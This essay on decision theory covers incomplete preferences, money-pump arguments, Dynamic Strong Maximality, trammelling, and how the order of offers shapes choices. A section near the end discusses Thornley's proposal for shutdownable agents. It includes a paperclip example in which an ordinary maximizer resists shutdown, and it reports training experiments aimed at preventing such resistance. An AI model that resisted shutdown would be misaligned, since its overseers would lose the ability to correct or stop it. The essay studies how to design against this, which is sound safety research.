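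The rule can require a choice against a preference even when the preferences don't form a circle. Suppose a candidate prefers a full professorship (A) to an associate professorship (B), and B to an assistant professorship (C), but has a gap between A and C because the pay and titles are so different. The candidate turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because A is better, so the candidate must take C despite preferring B. Thornley's first step does not prevent this, because C is not worse than A.

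Strict preferences must therefore be fully transitive, not just free of circles. Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for transitivity too, but *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on completeness to rule out preferences like this candidate's. Someone who accepts gaps therefore needs another reason to think strict preferences are transitive. If they are, an agent with gaps can follow the rejected-option rule without ever giving up an option it prefers. An agent with circular preferences must sometimes give up what it prefers, and the rule may forbid every option it has.

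## Rules for whole plans, and whether they give the agent a utility function

In the single-sweetening case, an owner who swaps the egg (A) for the album (B) is then offered the egg plus a dollar (A+). All four rules let the owner refuse the first swap and keep A, although they could have had A+. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

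The agent can avoid this by comparing plans instead of single trades. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it could reach. The owner has three plans: keep the egg, swap it and keep the album, or swap it and then take A+. Ending with A+ is better than ending with A, so the owner should not keep the egg.

### The Caprice Rule

Thornley proposed a rule of this kind, the Caprice Rule, in reply to *Why Not Subagents?*. It treats an agent with preferential gaps as having several utility functions. The agent prefers X to Y if X scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. If X scores higher on one function and Y on another, the agent has a gap between them. The rule has two parts:

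- Never follow a sequence of trades if the result of another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the sequences that remain.

Two functions are enough for the egg and the album. Both value money, but one favours the egg and the other favours the album.

| Outcome | Egg-favouring utility | Album-favouring utility |
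|---|---|---|
| A- (egg minus a dollar) | 9 | 1 |
| A (egg) | 10 | 2 |
| A+ (egg plus a dollar) | 11 | 3 |
| B (album) | 0 | 10 |

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so the Caprice Rule forbids keeping the egg when A+ is available. Neither A+ nor B scores higher than the other on both, so the owner may aim for either.

The Caprice Rule implies the rejected-option rule. If the owner could have kept A, any sequence that ends with A- is worse on both functions than keeping A. The implication holds only if "available" sequences include those the agent could have followed from the start, even if it is now too late to follow them. An owner who already has the album and considers only the remaining sequences would find a gap between B and A-, so the rule would not forbid taking A-.

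### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen worked out a more exact rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). DSM builds on strong maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent using strong maximality first eliminates every option that it strictly disprefers to another. It then eliminates any option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and keeps doing so until no such options remain.

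The extra step matters only if preferences are not transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Ordinary maximality permits both X and Z, because the agent prefers nothing to either. Strong maximality permits only X, because the agent is indifferent between Z and Y, which is already ruled out.

Now let M(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans among those still available at point n, and let M(0) be the same set at the start. DSM permits a plan p at point n if and only if:

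(a) p ∈ M(n), and

(b) there is no q ∈ M(n) such that q ∈ M(0) but p ∉ M(0).

Condition (a) requires the chosen plan to be acceptable among those that remain. Condition (b) breaks ties between such plans by requiring the agent to choose one that was also acceptable at the start, if there is one.

A slightly longer series of offers illustrates both conditions. The owner starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If they do, someone offers them A+ for the album. If they refuse, someone offers them A-. The owner can therefore end with the egg (A), A+, A- or the album (B), and M(0) contains only the plans that end with A+ or B.

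- At the first offer, the owner must take the album. Keeping the egg would leave them with A, which is worse than A+.
- At the second offer, they may take A+ or refuse, because refusing can still lead to B.
- At the third offer, only B and A- remain. The owner has a gap between them, so both satisfy condition (a). But B was acceptable at the start and A- was not, so condition (b) requires the owner to keep the album.

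The rejected-option rule would give the same answer at the third offer, but it would let the owner keep the egg at the first.

DSM also handles the Precaution Money Pump without any special caution. Its possible outcomes are A, A-, A--, B and B-. Only A and B are acceptable at the start, so the agent refuses to pay a dollar to keep its egg.

The two rules also differ once an agent has made a mistake. Suppose it has given up both the egg and the album and must choose between the egg minus a dollar and the album minus a dollar. The rejected-option rule forbids both. DSM permits both, because neither was acceptable at the start, so condition (b) has no effect. DSM also never makes an agent choose against a preference. The candidate who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, had to take C under the rejected-option rule after turning down A, but would take B under DSM.

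However, DSM does not help someone with circular preferences. In the dean's office, strong maximality eliminates all three contracts, because for each one there is another the candidate prefers. Bradley proved that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, which forbids any circle in which each option is at least as preferred as the next and at least one preference is strict. This condition is weaker than transitivity and allows gaps.

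### What Petersen proved

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proved that DSM makes agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences invulnerable, under several assumptions about how they plan.

The simplest method is naive choice. At each point, the agent picks an acceptable plan from those that remain and takes the plan's first step, without considering whether it will follow the rest. Under certainty, a naive agent that follows DSM can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. It may switch between acceptable plans, but it never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have had.

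For cases with chance events, Petersen makes three further assumptions:

- The agent values a plan by averaging over what might happen, weighting each possibility by its probability.
- Its preferences between plans do not change as it goes along.
- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

In that case, naive choice with DSM is still enough. The third assumption fails if, for example, someone decides whether to put money in a box by predicting how the agent would react to finding it.

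Petersen drops the third assumption for agents that use backward induction, which he calls sophisticated choice. When several later options are acceptable, these agents cannot predict which one they will take. So Petersen uses a method from Rabinowicz in which the agent solves the problem separately for each possible later choice and then compares the results. This can still lead to a dominated plan with strong maximality alone, because each step compares only the options at that point, but it cannot with DSM.

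In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) stated the negative result more generally: ordinary maximal choice and backward induction do not guarantee that an agent with incomplete preferences will act consistently over time, even if its preferences contain no circles. His later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, looks for the most permissive suitable rule for agents with transitive preferences. The philosophy directory PhilPeople lists it as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

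Wentworth doubted that we can learn much about real-world agents from examples with two or three offers. In a small decision tree, most trades have no chance of happening, and he expected the problem to matter less when an agent has many opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that his proofs hold for trees of any size or complexity. But they require the agent to compare all its plans, and the number of plans grows very quickly as offers are added.

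### Offers nobody foresaw

An agent can also face an offer it never considered. Suppose the owner of the egg thinks they have a single choice between the egg and the album, and takes the album. Someone then unexpectedly offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. If the owner treats this as a separate problem, both options are acceptable, and they may end up a dollar poorer than if they had kept the egg.

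Petersen's Global-DSM prevents this by joining the new tree to the old one. The agent applies the same two conditions, but works out M(0) from the start of the combined tree, including the options it has just discovered. The combined tree contains A, B and A-, and A- is worse than A, so the owner must keep the album.

This protection has a side effect that Petersen calls trammelling, the gradual loss of preferential gaps in behaviour. The owner has no preference between B and A-, but will now reliably choose B. If enough surprises have this effect, the agent might eventually act as if it had a complete ranking.

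Surprises that bring no new outcomes do not cause trammelling. If someone unexpectedly offers the original egg back to an owner who took the album, the owner may accept or refuse. An owner who kept the egg may also be surprised to learn that taking the album would have led to A+. Petersen attributes this missed gain to ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake.

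To handle unforeseen offers, Petersen strengthens his assumption about preferences to full transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. Offered X or Z, it may take Z. If Y then appears unexpectedly, it can trade Z for Y, but it has already given up X, which it prefers to Y. If its preferences were transitive, it would prefer X to Z and so would not have taken Z.

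Petersen also gives a limit on how far trammelling can go. He divides all outcomes into comparability classes, where the agent can compare two outcomes if and only if they are in the same class. If the agent has transitive preferences and there are no chance events, it may still choose any available outcome that is among the best in its class, however many surprises it has faced. So there are always at least as many outcomes it may choose as there are classes.

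For example, suppose the only outcomes are three versions of the egg and three of the album, and the agent can never compare an egg with an album. There are two classes, so the agent is always free to choose between the best egg and the best album, but it may lose its freedom to choose among the others.

The result depends on dividing outcomes into classes, and many ordinary gaps do not allow this. The owner may have a gap between the egg and the album but prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. No division into classes fits these preferences, because the egg plus a million is comparable with both the plain egg and the album, which are not comparable with each other. The classes also need best outcomes, which do not exist if someone can always add another dollar. Petersen's limit is therefore more useful for an agent designed with permanent gaps between fixed groups of outcomes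 than for the owner of the egg.

### Does choosing a plan complete the preferences?

*Why Not Subagents?* generalizes from the example of John, David and their pizza to the claim that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization." Any system that prefers Y to X but has gaps between Z and both of them can gain in the same way, by filling in the missing preferences at random before it trades. It can repeat this until no such combination is left. The remaining gaps then behave like indifference, so a single utility function can represent the system's preferences.

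The argument assumes that the system refuses every trade across a gap, as the strict-improvement rule requires. Petersen replied that this refusal causes the loss, since an agent that follows DSM avoids dominated plans without completing its preferences. Wentworth and his co-author, David Lorell, also acknowledge that their model is odd in one respect, because its traders ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they agree to give up vetoes.

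Even so, part of the argument survives when plans involve chance. Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and there is then a 50 per cent chance that someone will offer A+. The owner has three plans:

| Plan | Result | Egg-favouring utility | Album-favouring utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | A | 10 | 2 |
| Swap, and keep the album whatever happens | B | 0 | 10 |
| Swap, and take A+ if someone offers it | A+ or B, 50 per cent each | 5.5 | 6.5 |

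No plan beats another on both functions, so the Caprice Rule permits all three. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to choose between the plan of always keeping the egg and the plan of always keeping the album. They have an even chance of ending up with either. The third plan also gives them an even chance of the album, but otherwise gives them the egg plus a dollar. So choosing at random between two permitted plans can be worse than following a third.

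The agent can avoid this by treating each way of randomizing as a plan of its own. But if it rejects every plan that some random mixture beats, each plan it still permits maximizes some weighted average of its utility functions. With a weight of 0.45 on the egg-favouring function and 0.55 on the other, for example, the third plan scores 6.05, against 5.6 for keeping the egg and 5.5 for keeping the album. An agent following this plan therefore acts as if it had a single utility function.

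Wentworth made a similar objection to DSM. He argued that the agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. In his view, trammelling still happens under the rule, but all of it happens at the start.

Petersen's answer, developed with Eric Chen, is to distinguish the options an agent may choose from the one it does choose. They give the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. That does not mean the mule prefers hay, and next time it may go to the water.

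Likewise, an observer who sees the owner of the egg follow the third plan might conclude that the owner uses the weights 0.45 and 0.55. With those weights, A+ scores 6.6 and the album 5.5, so the observer would predict that the owner will always choose A+ over the album. But an owner with a gap between A+ and the album may choose either. A complete ranking can therefore fit what the owner did and still wrongly predict what they will do when the options change.

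This answer is weaker if the agent treats its whole life as a single decision, because every later choice is then part of the original plan. If that plan is as good as any random mixture of plans, one set of weights describes everything the agent does, including what it would do after every event it planned for. The agent's original preferences still don't fully determine those weights. Wentworth thought this initial freedom was of little use for AI safety, which is concerned with how the system behaves once it is running.

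### What an observer can infer from a memory

The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq made a related objection to the rejected-option rule. An agent with gaps in its preferences and a memory of its refusals can look just like an agent with a complete ranking. After giving up the egg, the owner always keeps the album when someone offers the egg minus a dollar, so an observer could conclude that the owner prefers the album.

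Thornley replied that this depends on what the preferences are about. If they are about objects and money, the observer is wrong, because no single ranking of the album and the egg minus a dollar explains the choices in both cases. An owner who gave up the egg always refuses the egg minus a dollar, while an owner who never had the chance to keep the egg is free to choose either. If the preferences are about whole histories, the observer can rank "the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg" separately from "the egg minus a dollar", because they are different outcomes.

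Once histories count as outcomes, however, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let h be a complete record of what an agent observes and does, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is one the agent would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The agent always gets the maximum utility of 1 by doing what it does anyway. This is true of a robot that only twitches, and also of the candidate who pays the dean $60 per lap, since U assigns 1 to histories in which the candidate pays. If the agent sometimes acts at random, U can assign 1 to every action it might take.

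An agent that follows the rejected-option rule can be described as a utility maximizer, but so can an agent that loses money forever. Gustafsson excludes this kind of explanation by limiting how outcomes can be redescribed. The description also does not show that the agent will have the dangerous tendencies Omohundro predicted, which depend on what the utility function rewards. A function that rewards only the number of chess games won gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, while one that rewards twitching whatever happens does not.

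Utility functions over actions can also describe capable agents. For example, a trading system could copy a skilled profit maximizer whenever the maximizer would act legally, and otherwise make no trade. Suppose its utility is 1 for following this policy and 0 for departing from it. The system then maximizes utility and can trade as well as the profit maximizer within the law, but it has no reason to break the law for a larger profit.

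Such a system might still be hard to build, because a developer can measure profit every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The system also might not keep its constraints when it designs a successor. Bales similarly argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that knowing which goals an AI is likely to develop is sometimes more important than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

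Another objection is that an agent with complete preferences would be simpler to build than one with gaps and DSM, and would need no such rule. A complete agent could match the other's behaviour in any one situation, but it would not always respond to changes in the same way, and some proposals for AI safety depend on this difference.

### Gaps about when to shut down

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist shutdown. An agent may give up resources to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, or to cause shutdown if it prefers to stop, but an agent with a preferential gap between the two might do neither.

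DSM alone does not ensure this. In the single-sweetening case, it requires the owner to give up the egg because the album can lead to a better egg. Suppose the egg stands for outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and the album for outcomes in which someone does. An agent following DSM might then interfere with the button because this leads to a better outcome later. Petersen pointed out that DSM would still permit the agent to end up on either side of the gap, but agreed that Thornley's proposal needs further conditions.

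*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) describes an agent that has preferences between possible futures only if they last equally long before shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent never regards a length as possible after one action but impossible after another, so its actual choices are between lotteries that give some probability to all the same lengths. He also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes all the ice creams on a prize wheel equally would not bribe the seller to bias it.

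It follows that the agent will not pay to change when it shuts down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90 per cent) | 3 paperclips (10 per cent) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10 per cent) | 2 paperclips (90 per cent) | 1.8 |

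An ordinary maximizer would resist shutdown, but Thornley's agent allows it, because allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late. This conclusion depends on resistance using resources that the agent could otherwise put toward its goals, which Thornley argues it almost always does. An exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that happens to be the best place for the factory.

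Sometimes one option is better if shutdown comes early and another is better if it comes late. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent then takes each possible shutdown time, works out the option's expected utility if shutdown comes then, and adds up the results, ignoring how likely each time is. The agent can therefore make long-term investments, such as giving up $1 now for $3 later, even though it might shut down before the money arrives.

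This changes what is at stake in the dispute over trammelling, because an agent's choices can be complete without making it the kind of maximizer that Omohundro predicted. Thornley's agent can rank any two lotteries that allow the same finite set of lengths, and he expects a competent agent to face only lotteries with the same possible lengths. Its preferences may therefore look complete in practice, but no ordinary utility function over futures can represent them. An expected-utility maximizer that values one future more than another wants to make the better one more likely, whereas this agent does not care how likely the different lengths are.

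Researchers have begun training agents to behave this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes Cullen and colleagues' experiments in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. Agents collect coins and can press buttons that make the game last longer. The reward function trains them to make each possible length equally likely and to collect as many coins as they can for each length. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained with this reward also chose randomly between lengths in new environments. In tests that differed from their training, they were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they shut down.

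## How the order of offers decides where the agent ends up

Both DSM and the rejected-option rule make an agent's choice depend on options it can no longer get. Choices are therefore path-dependent, meaning that two agents with the same preferences, holding and current offer may choose differently because their earlier options differed.

Suppose two tenants score flats from 0 to 5 on size and on location, in that order. They prefer one flat to another only if it is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Each lives in a tiny flat in an excellent location, (1, 5), and a landlord offers each a large flat in a poor location, (4, 1). They prefer neither flat to the other. The first tenant has never turned anything down, so they may accept. The second tenant once gave up a flat that scored (5, 1), which they prefer to (4, 1), so under the rejected-option rule they must refuse.

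Earlier refusals can even reverse which option the agent may choose. A tenant choosing between (4, 1) and (1, 4) may take only (1, 4) if they have turned down (5, 1), and only (4, 1) if they have turned down (1, 5). *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* uses a similar pair of histories, in which the same two options remain but the agent must make opposite choices to avoid a loss.

Wentworth's earlier essay, *Why Subagents?*, explains path dependence as hidden state. In its example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The inconsistency disappears if "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" count as two states that look the same from outside. For the tenants, the hidden state is the list of flats they have turned down.

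### Steering an agent without making it worse off

Someone who controls the order of offers can use path dependence to choose where the agent ends up. Suppose a tenant lives in a flat that scores (1, 1), and a landlord shows them flats scoring (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), one at a time. All three beat the current flat, but none beats another.

If the tenant accepts every move the rule permits, they end up in whichever flat the landlord shows last. If they move only for a strict improvement, they take the first flat and stay there. A landlord who doesn't know how the tenant chooses can fill a particular flat by showing only that one.

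A landlord can also use a tenant's refusals. Suppose the landlord wants to keep the tenant in (1, 5) and knows that a rival will soon offer (4, 1). The landlord could offer (5, 1) first. If the tenant refuses, the rule requires the tenant to refuse the rival's offer too. The tactic is risky because the tenant may accept (5, 1).

None of this can leave the tenant in a flat they rank below one the landlord has shown them. To see why, suppose they rank no flat they have seen so far above their present flat, h, and the landlord now shows them x.

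- If x beats h, the tenant accepts. No earlier flat beats x, because by transitivity it would also beat h.
- If h beats x, the tenant refuses, and still no flat they have seen beats h.
- If neither beats the other, refusing again leaves them with h. The rule lets them accept only if no flat they have turned down beats x.

The same is therefore true after every offer. This argument requires that the tenant can always keep what they have and never refuses an improvement. Unlike Thornley's proof, it does not require the tenant to know the offers in advance. Without the rule, a tenant could move from (5, 1) to (1, 5) and then to (4, 1), which is worse than where they started.

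The tenant loses control over which of the unbeaten flats they get, and may also lose money. Suppose each move costs $500, and the tenant goes from (1, 5) to (3, 3) and then to (5, 1). Skipping the middle flat would have saved them $500. The rejected-option rule does not prevent this, because nobody offered them (5, 1) for a total of $500. DSM would prevent it, but only if the tenant knew about both offers from the start.

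Some gains also require accepting more than one offer. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each refuse any deal that makes them worse off. In one deal, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In another, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first deal and Bob refuses the second, although together they would give Alice two extra peppers, one of which she could pass to Bob. One speaker expects intelligent traders to find such gains. The other replies that many real systems never lose money through a cycle of trades but still miss gains like this. An agent with two criteria can miss them in the same way, as in the single-sweetening case.

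### Agendas in voting

*Why Subagents?* compares an agent with preferential gaps to a committee in which every member has a veto. For the tenant, one member would care only about size and the other only about location. Most legislatures decide by majority instead, so whoever sets the agenda can steer the vote to a bad outcome.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with four policies and three voters:

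| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | z, w, x, y |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 3 | y, z, w, x |

The current policy is z, and the chair wants w. The chair proposes y, then x, then w. If the voters consider only the current vote, each proposal wins by two votes to one. The legislature ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z to w. The political scientist Richard McKelvey pointed out in 1976 that a chair can exploit circular majorities in this way.

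The rejected-option rule would have limited the damage. Once the legislature had given up z for y, the rule would have forbidden both x and w, because a majority prefers z to each of them. The legislature would have kept y, which a majority prefers to z. But a majority also prefers x to y, so the rule would sometimes overrule the majority, just as it overrules a candidate with circular preferences.

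Voters who think ahead can hold the chair to x if the chair must fix the whole agenda in advance. But Ali and colleagues show that a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote gets w again, even when voters think ahead, provided there are at least three rounds. At the first vote, the voters can foresee that approving y will lead to w and rejecting it will lead to x. A majority prefers w to x, so y passes.

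The chair's method works whenever, for every policy other than the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer. A single agent with transitive preferences can't be exploited this way, because a chain of improvements can never lead it to something worse. With side payments, the method works under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, but each criterion in the tenant's ranking acts as a veto.

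A proposal that would beat every other in a direct vote can still lose because of its place in the agenda. Under the successive procedure, a legislature votes on one proposal at a time and adopts the first that wins a majority. According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), when voters vote sincerely, such a proposal is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last. The tenant, by contrast, would end up with a flat that beats every other wherever it came in the order.

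### Choosing from a list

Rubinstein and Salant (2006) study order more generally in *A model of choice from lists*, where a person sees options one after another and ends up with one of them. They propose a consistency condition called partition independence. It holds if splitting any list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners in their original order gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that this is equivalent to requiring that deleting an option the person did not choose never changes the choice.

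The only choosers who meet these conditions have a complete, transitive ranking and use the order of offers only to break ties. Within each group of equally good options, they always take either the first or the last.

The rule-following tenant who accepts every permitted move fails the test. From the list (5, 1), (1, 5), (4, 1), they choose (1, 5), because the rule bars (4, 1) once they have given up (5, 1). Deleting (5, 1), which they did not choose, changes their final choice to (4, 1). This is the same difference as between the two tenants at the start, and it means that no complete ranking with a tie-breaking habit can describe how this tenant chooses.

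A tenant who moves only for a strict improvement fails too. Offered (4, 1), (1, 5) and (5, 1) in that order, they choose (5, 1), but without (4, 1) they start with (1, 5) and stay there. Rubinstein and Salant call this simple procedure successive choice. The chooser keeps one option in a "register" and replaces it only when a new option defeats it. The rejected-option rule needs more than one register, because the tenant must also remember flats they no longer have.

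A complete ranking removes the effect of order only if the person ends up with one option. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026), voters may approve several candidates, and they approve each acceptable candidate unless they have already seen a better one. This is almost the rejected-option rule. A voter who finds three candidates acceptable and ranks them a, b, c from best to worst approves all three if they appear from worst to best, but only a if a appears first.

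People favour both ends of a list. Judges at the Eurovision Song Contest and at figure-skating championships tend to give higher marks to the last few contestants. In an experiment by Liu and Simonson, people saw ten products and decided after each whether to keep their current choice or replace it. Of those who bought the product they ended up with, about 14 per cent bought the first and 18 per cent the second. If order made no difference, each share would be 10 per cent.

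### The house that got away

Sometimes an agent should take something worse than what it refused. Suppose a house buyer turned down a large, well-placed house that scored (5, 5) last year because they wrongly expected to find one just as good for less money. This year they can find only houses that score (4, 1) and (1, 4), and they are still renting a room that scores (0, 0).

Either house would be better than the room. But the buyer has refused a house they prefer to both, so the rule, read literally, bars them from taking either house or staying in the room. If the rule applies only to new acquisitions, the buyer may stay in the room but can't leave it until a house as good as the one they refused appears.

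Thornley's proof does not cover this case, because a buyer who had known this year's market would have bought the house last year. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that an agent's preferences are not necessarily to blame when it does badly because it did not know what was coming.

Some people do behave like this buyer. After missing a good offer, they become less likely to accept a later one that is worse but still worthwhile, a tendency psychologists call inaction inertia. Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Inaction Inertia Effect*, repeated the original experiment with 436 people in Brazil and matched its results in 6 of 12 comparisons. In three of the four original scenarios, people were less willing to accept the new offer when it was much worse than the missed one than when it was only slightly worse. Lu et al. (2016) regard taking the later offer as economically rational,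 because the person still benefits from it.

The buyer misjudged what the market would offer. In a similar example from *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David keep a mushroom pizza, hoping to swap it for sausage. The mushroom pizza becomes less useful to them as time runs out, or if fewer vegetarians turn up than they expected, so a refusal that made sense early on may not make sense later.

The rule can also forbid trading back when the agent's needs have changed. Suppose a tenant gives up a central flat for a large one, then loses their car and wants to move back, which costs $500. The rule forbids the move even though it compares options by the agent's present preferences. However much the tenant now values location, the old flat with the fee is worse than the old flat without it, which they gave up earlier.

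Price changes cause the same problem. Someone sells a house for $400,000 to take a job abroad, the job falls through, and the house now costs $420,000. Buying it back looks just like paying to recover the Fabergé egg, but it may be sensible.

### When an old refusal should stop counting

One repair is to bar an option only if another option remains unbarred. The lost house beats both of this year's houses and the rented room, so the rule would otherwise bar all three, and the buyer may choose freely among them. This works only if the rule also applies to staying in the room. If it doesn't, the room remains unbarred and the buyer has to stay there.

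With this repair, missing one excellent house can remove the protection altogether. Suppose the buyer takes (4, 1), swaps it for (1, 4), and is then offered (3, 1). The rule should forbid this last house because it is worse than the first. But the missed house beats both (1, 4) and (3, 1), so the repair lifts every ban and the buyer may accept. DSM has the same weakness after a mistake such as refusing the excellent house.

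The buyer can reduce this drawback by ignoring only those refused options that beat everything now available. The buyer then ignores the lost house, but having refused (4, 1) still rules out (3, 1). This narrower fix can still leave someone with no permitted option. Suppose they have turned down (5, 1) and (1, 5) and must choose between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Neither refused option beats both available ones, so both refusals still count, and each rules out one of the available options.

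Another repair counts only options the agent held and so could have kept. The buyer never owned the lost house, so that house doesn't rule out any options. But like the held-item ban, this repair lets the agent pay for something it once refused to take for free. It also doesn't help the person who sold their house before going abroad.

Petersen's Global-DSM makes a related exception. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that the rule ignores outcomes the agent later discovers it could have reached through an option it refused. Counting those outcomes would sometimes leave the rule undefined.

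A third repair drops refusals based on information that is now outdated. The simplest version gives each refusal an expiry date, say one year. An exploiter can then swap the egg for the album, wait a year, and sell the egg back for a dollar more. An agent that remembers only the past year has the same weakness.

A better test is whether the agent, knowing what it knows now, would have preferred the refused option to everything it could get by refusing it. If so, the refusal was a mistake and no longer counts. The buyer would have preferred the lost house, so they may now buy another. The tenant without a car may return to the central flat, and the person whose job fell through may buy back their house. But learning that someone will offer the egg minus a dollar gives the owner who took the album no reason to prefer the original egg to the album, so their refusal still counts and the exploiter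 gets nothing.

This test requires the agent to remember both what it refused and why. It also leaves the agent open to exploitation by anyone who can change its mind. A landlord could persuade a tenant that location matters most, charge them to move, then persuade them that size matters most and charge them to move again. An agent with complete preferences would also pay for both moves.

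## Whether a past refusal is a reason to refuse now

The rejected-option rule and the repairs to it all assume that at least some past refusals should count. Gustafsson thinks that none should.

### The sunk-cost objection

His objection to the rule has three premises:

1. An owner who has swapped the egg (A) for the album (B) can no longer get A when someone offers the egg minus a dollar (A-). They can only take A- or keep B.
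2. The owner does not prefer B to A-.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. This is Decision-Tree Separability.

It follows that nothing counts against taking A-. Neither of the owner's present options brings back the chance to keep the whole egg, so that chance is a sunk cost, like the price of a non-refundable ticket. The first two premises only describe the situation, so anyone who thinks rationality requires the owner to keep the album must reject the third.

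The argument for the third premise in *Money-Pump Arguments* depends on which trade an owner who ends up with A- should regret. The first trade looks like the mistake, because the owner gave up the whole egg, which they prefer to A-. In the second they gave up only the album, which they don't prefer to A-. But an owner who had stopped after the first trade would have nothing to regret, so the argument also needs the paper's principle that later choices can't make an earlier one irrational.

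The owner could also assume that their earlier choice was rational. Giving up the egg was rational only if they were not going to end up with a worse egg, so they should now keep the album. Gustafsson rejects this argument because it doesn't explain why the owner should care, at the second offer, whether the first choice was rational.

Finally, the owner could redescribe the outcomes to include their history, and say that they dislike having been money-pumped. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to dislike this for its own sake. It is irrational to pay for something you could keep for free, but paying can be rational once the free option is gone.

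This reply limits what people may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that purely formal decision theory has no such limits. Someone might keep the album just to avoid giving another dollar to a person who has tricked them, and formal theory alone gives no grounds to fault that preference.

### Keeping to a plan

Under resolute choice, an agent sticks to the plan it has adopted even when it would otherwise choose differently. Edward McClennen, a main defender of this approach, argued that people who keep to their plans can satisfy their desires better than people who don't. For example, a candidate who resolves to keep contract A never pays the dean's upfront $20, but must turn down C despite preferring it.

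Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

| Version | What keeps the agent to the plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan even when it prefers not to | Once it prefers to deviate, the plan no longer serves its ends |
| Revision | Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it must change its preferences to escape, the original ones still seem irrational |
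| Constraint | Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate | People can deviate from their plans, and the original problem offers no way to remove later options |
| Second-order | It has a separate preference for being steadfast | That preference should already be part of its overall preferences |
| Fine-grained | It cares whether an outcome came from keeping to the plan | Having adopted a plan is no reason to care about it later |
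| Conservative | It follows the plan unless it prefers not to | If it has no preference either way, deviating is not irrational |

*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) questions an assumption behind the first two objections, that an agent's choices should be judged by its preferences between outcomes. Thoma argues that they should be judged by the agent's more basic desires. An agent could then avoid a money pump by choosing against its preferences at a crucial moment, or by changing them temporarily. She concludes that only agents who want stable dispositions to choose, over time and across situations, have to follow the standard rules of decision theory. Such an agent might dislike the rejected-option rule, because the rule makes its choices vary with its history.

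The Conservative Approach is the closest of the six to what Thornley proposes, since neither makes an agent with preferential gaps and transitive preferences act against a preference. In the Precaution Money Pump, the owner of the egg can pay a dollar at the start to avoid the later offers. If they plan to refuse everything, they never prefer an offer to the egg they hold, so they keep to the plan and pay nothing.

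Gustafsson's objection concerns the last offer, the album minus a dollar (B-). Presumably, the owner's only reason for not planning to end with B- was that they could have had B instead. They have since refused B, so this reason no longer applies, and taking B- would not be irrational. It would make refusing B look like a mistake, but the owner can't undo the refusal.

But keeping the egg would not be irrational either. Gustafsson accepts that an agent can follow the Conservative Approach without violating Decision-Tree Separability. The conflict arises only if rationality *requires* the agent to follow it. An owner who has the habit of keeping to plans does nothing wrong at the last offer and loses no money.

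Gustafsson needs his precautionary form of backward induction to conclude that this owner should still pay the first dollar. It disregards the owner's certainty that they will never take B-, which is harder to accept than the claim about sunk costs.

### Where a reason to keep a plan could come from

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that deciding to do something doesn't give you a reason to do it, because otherwise people could justify an unjustified action just by deciding on it. He thinks intentions create requirements of consistency instead. If you intend an end, you must also intend the means, but that doesn't show that the end is worth pursuing. On this view, an owner who intends to keep the album but takes A- is inconsistent, though they could restore consistency by giving up the intention.

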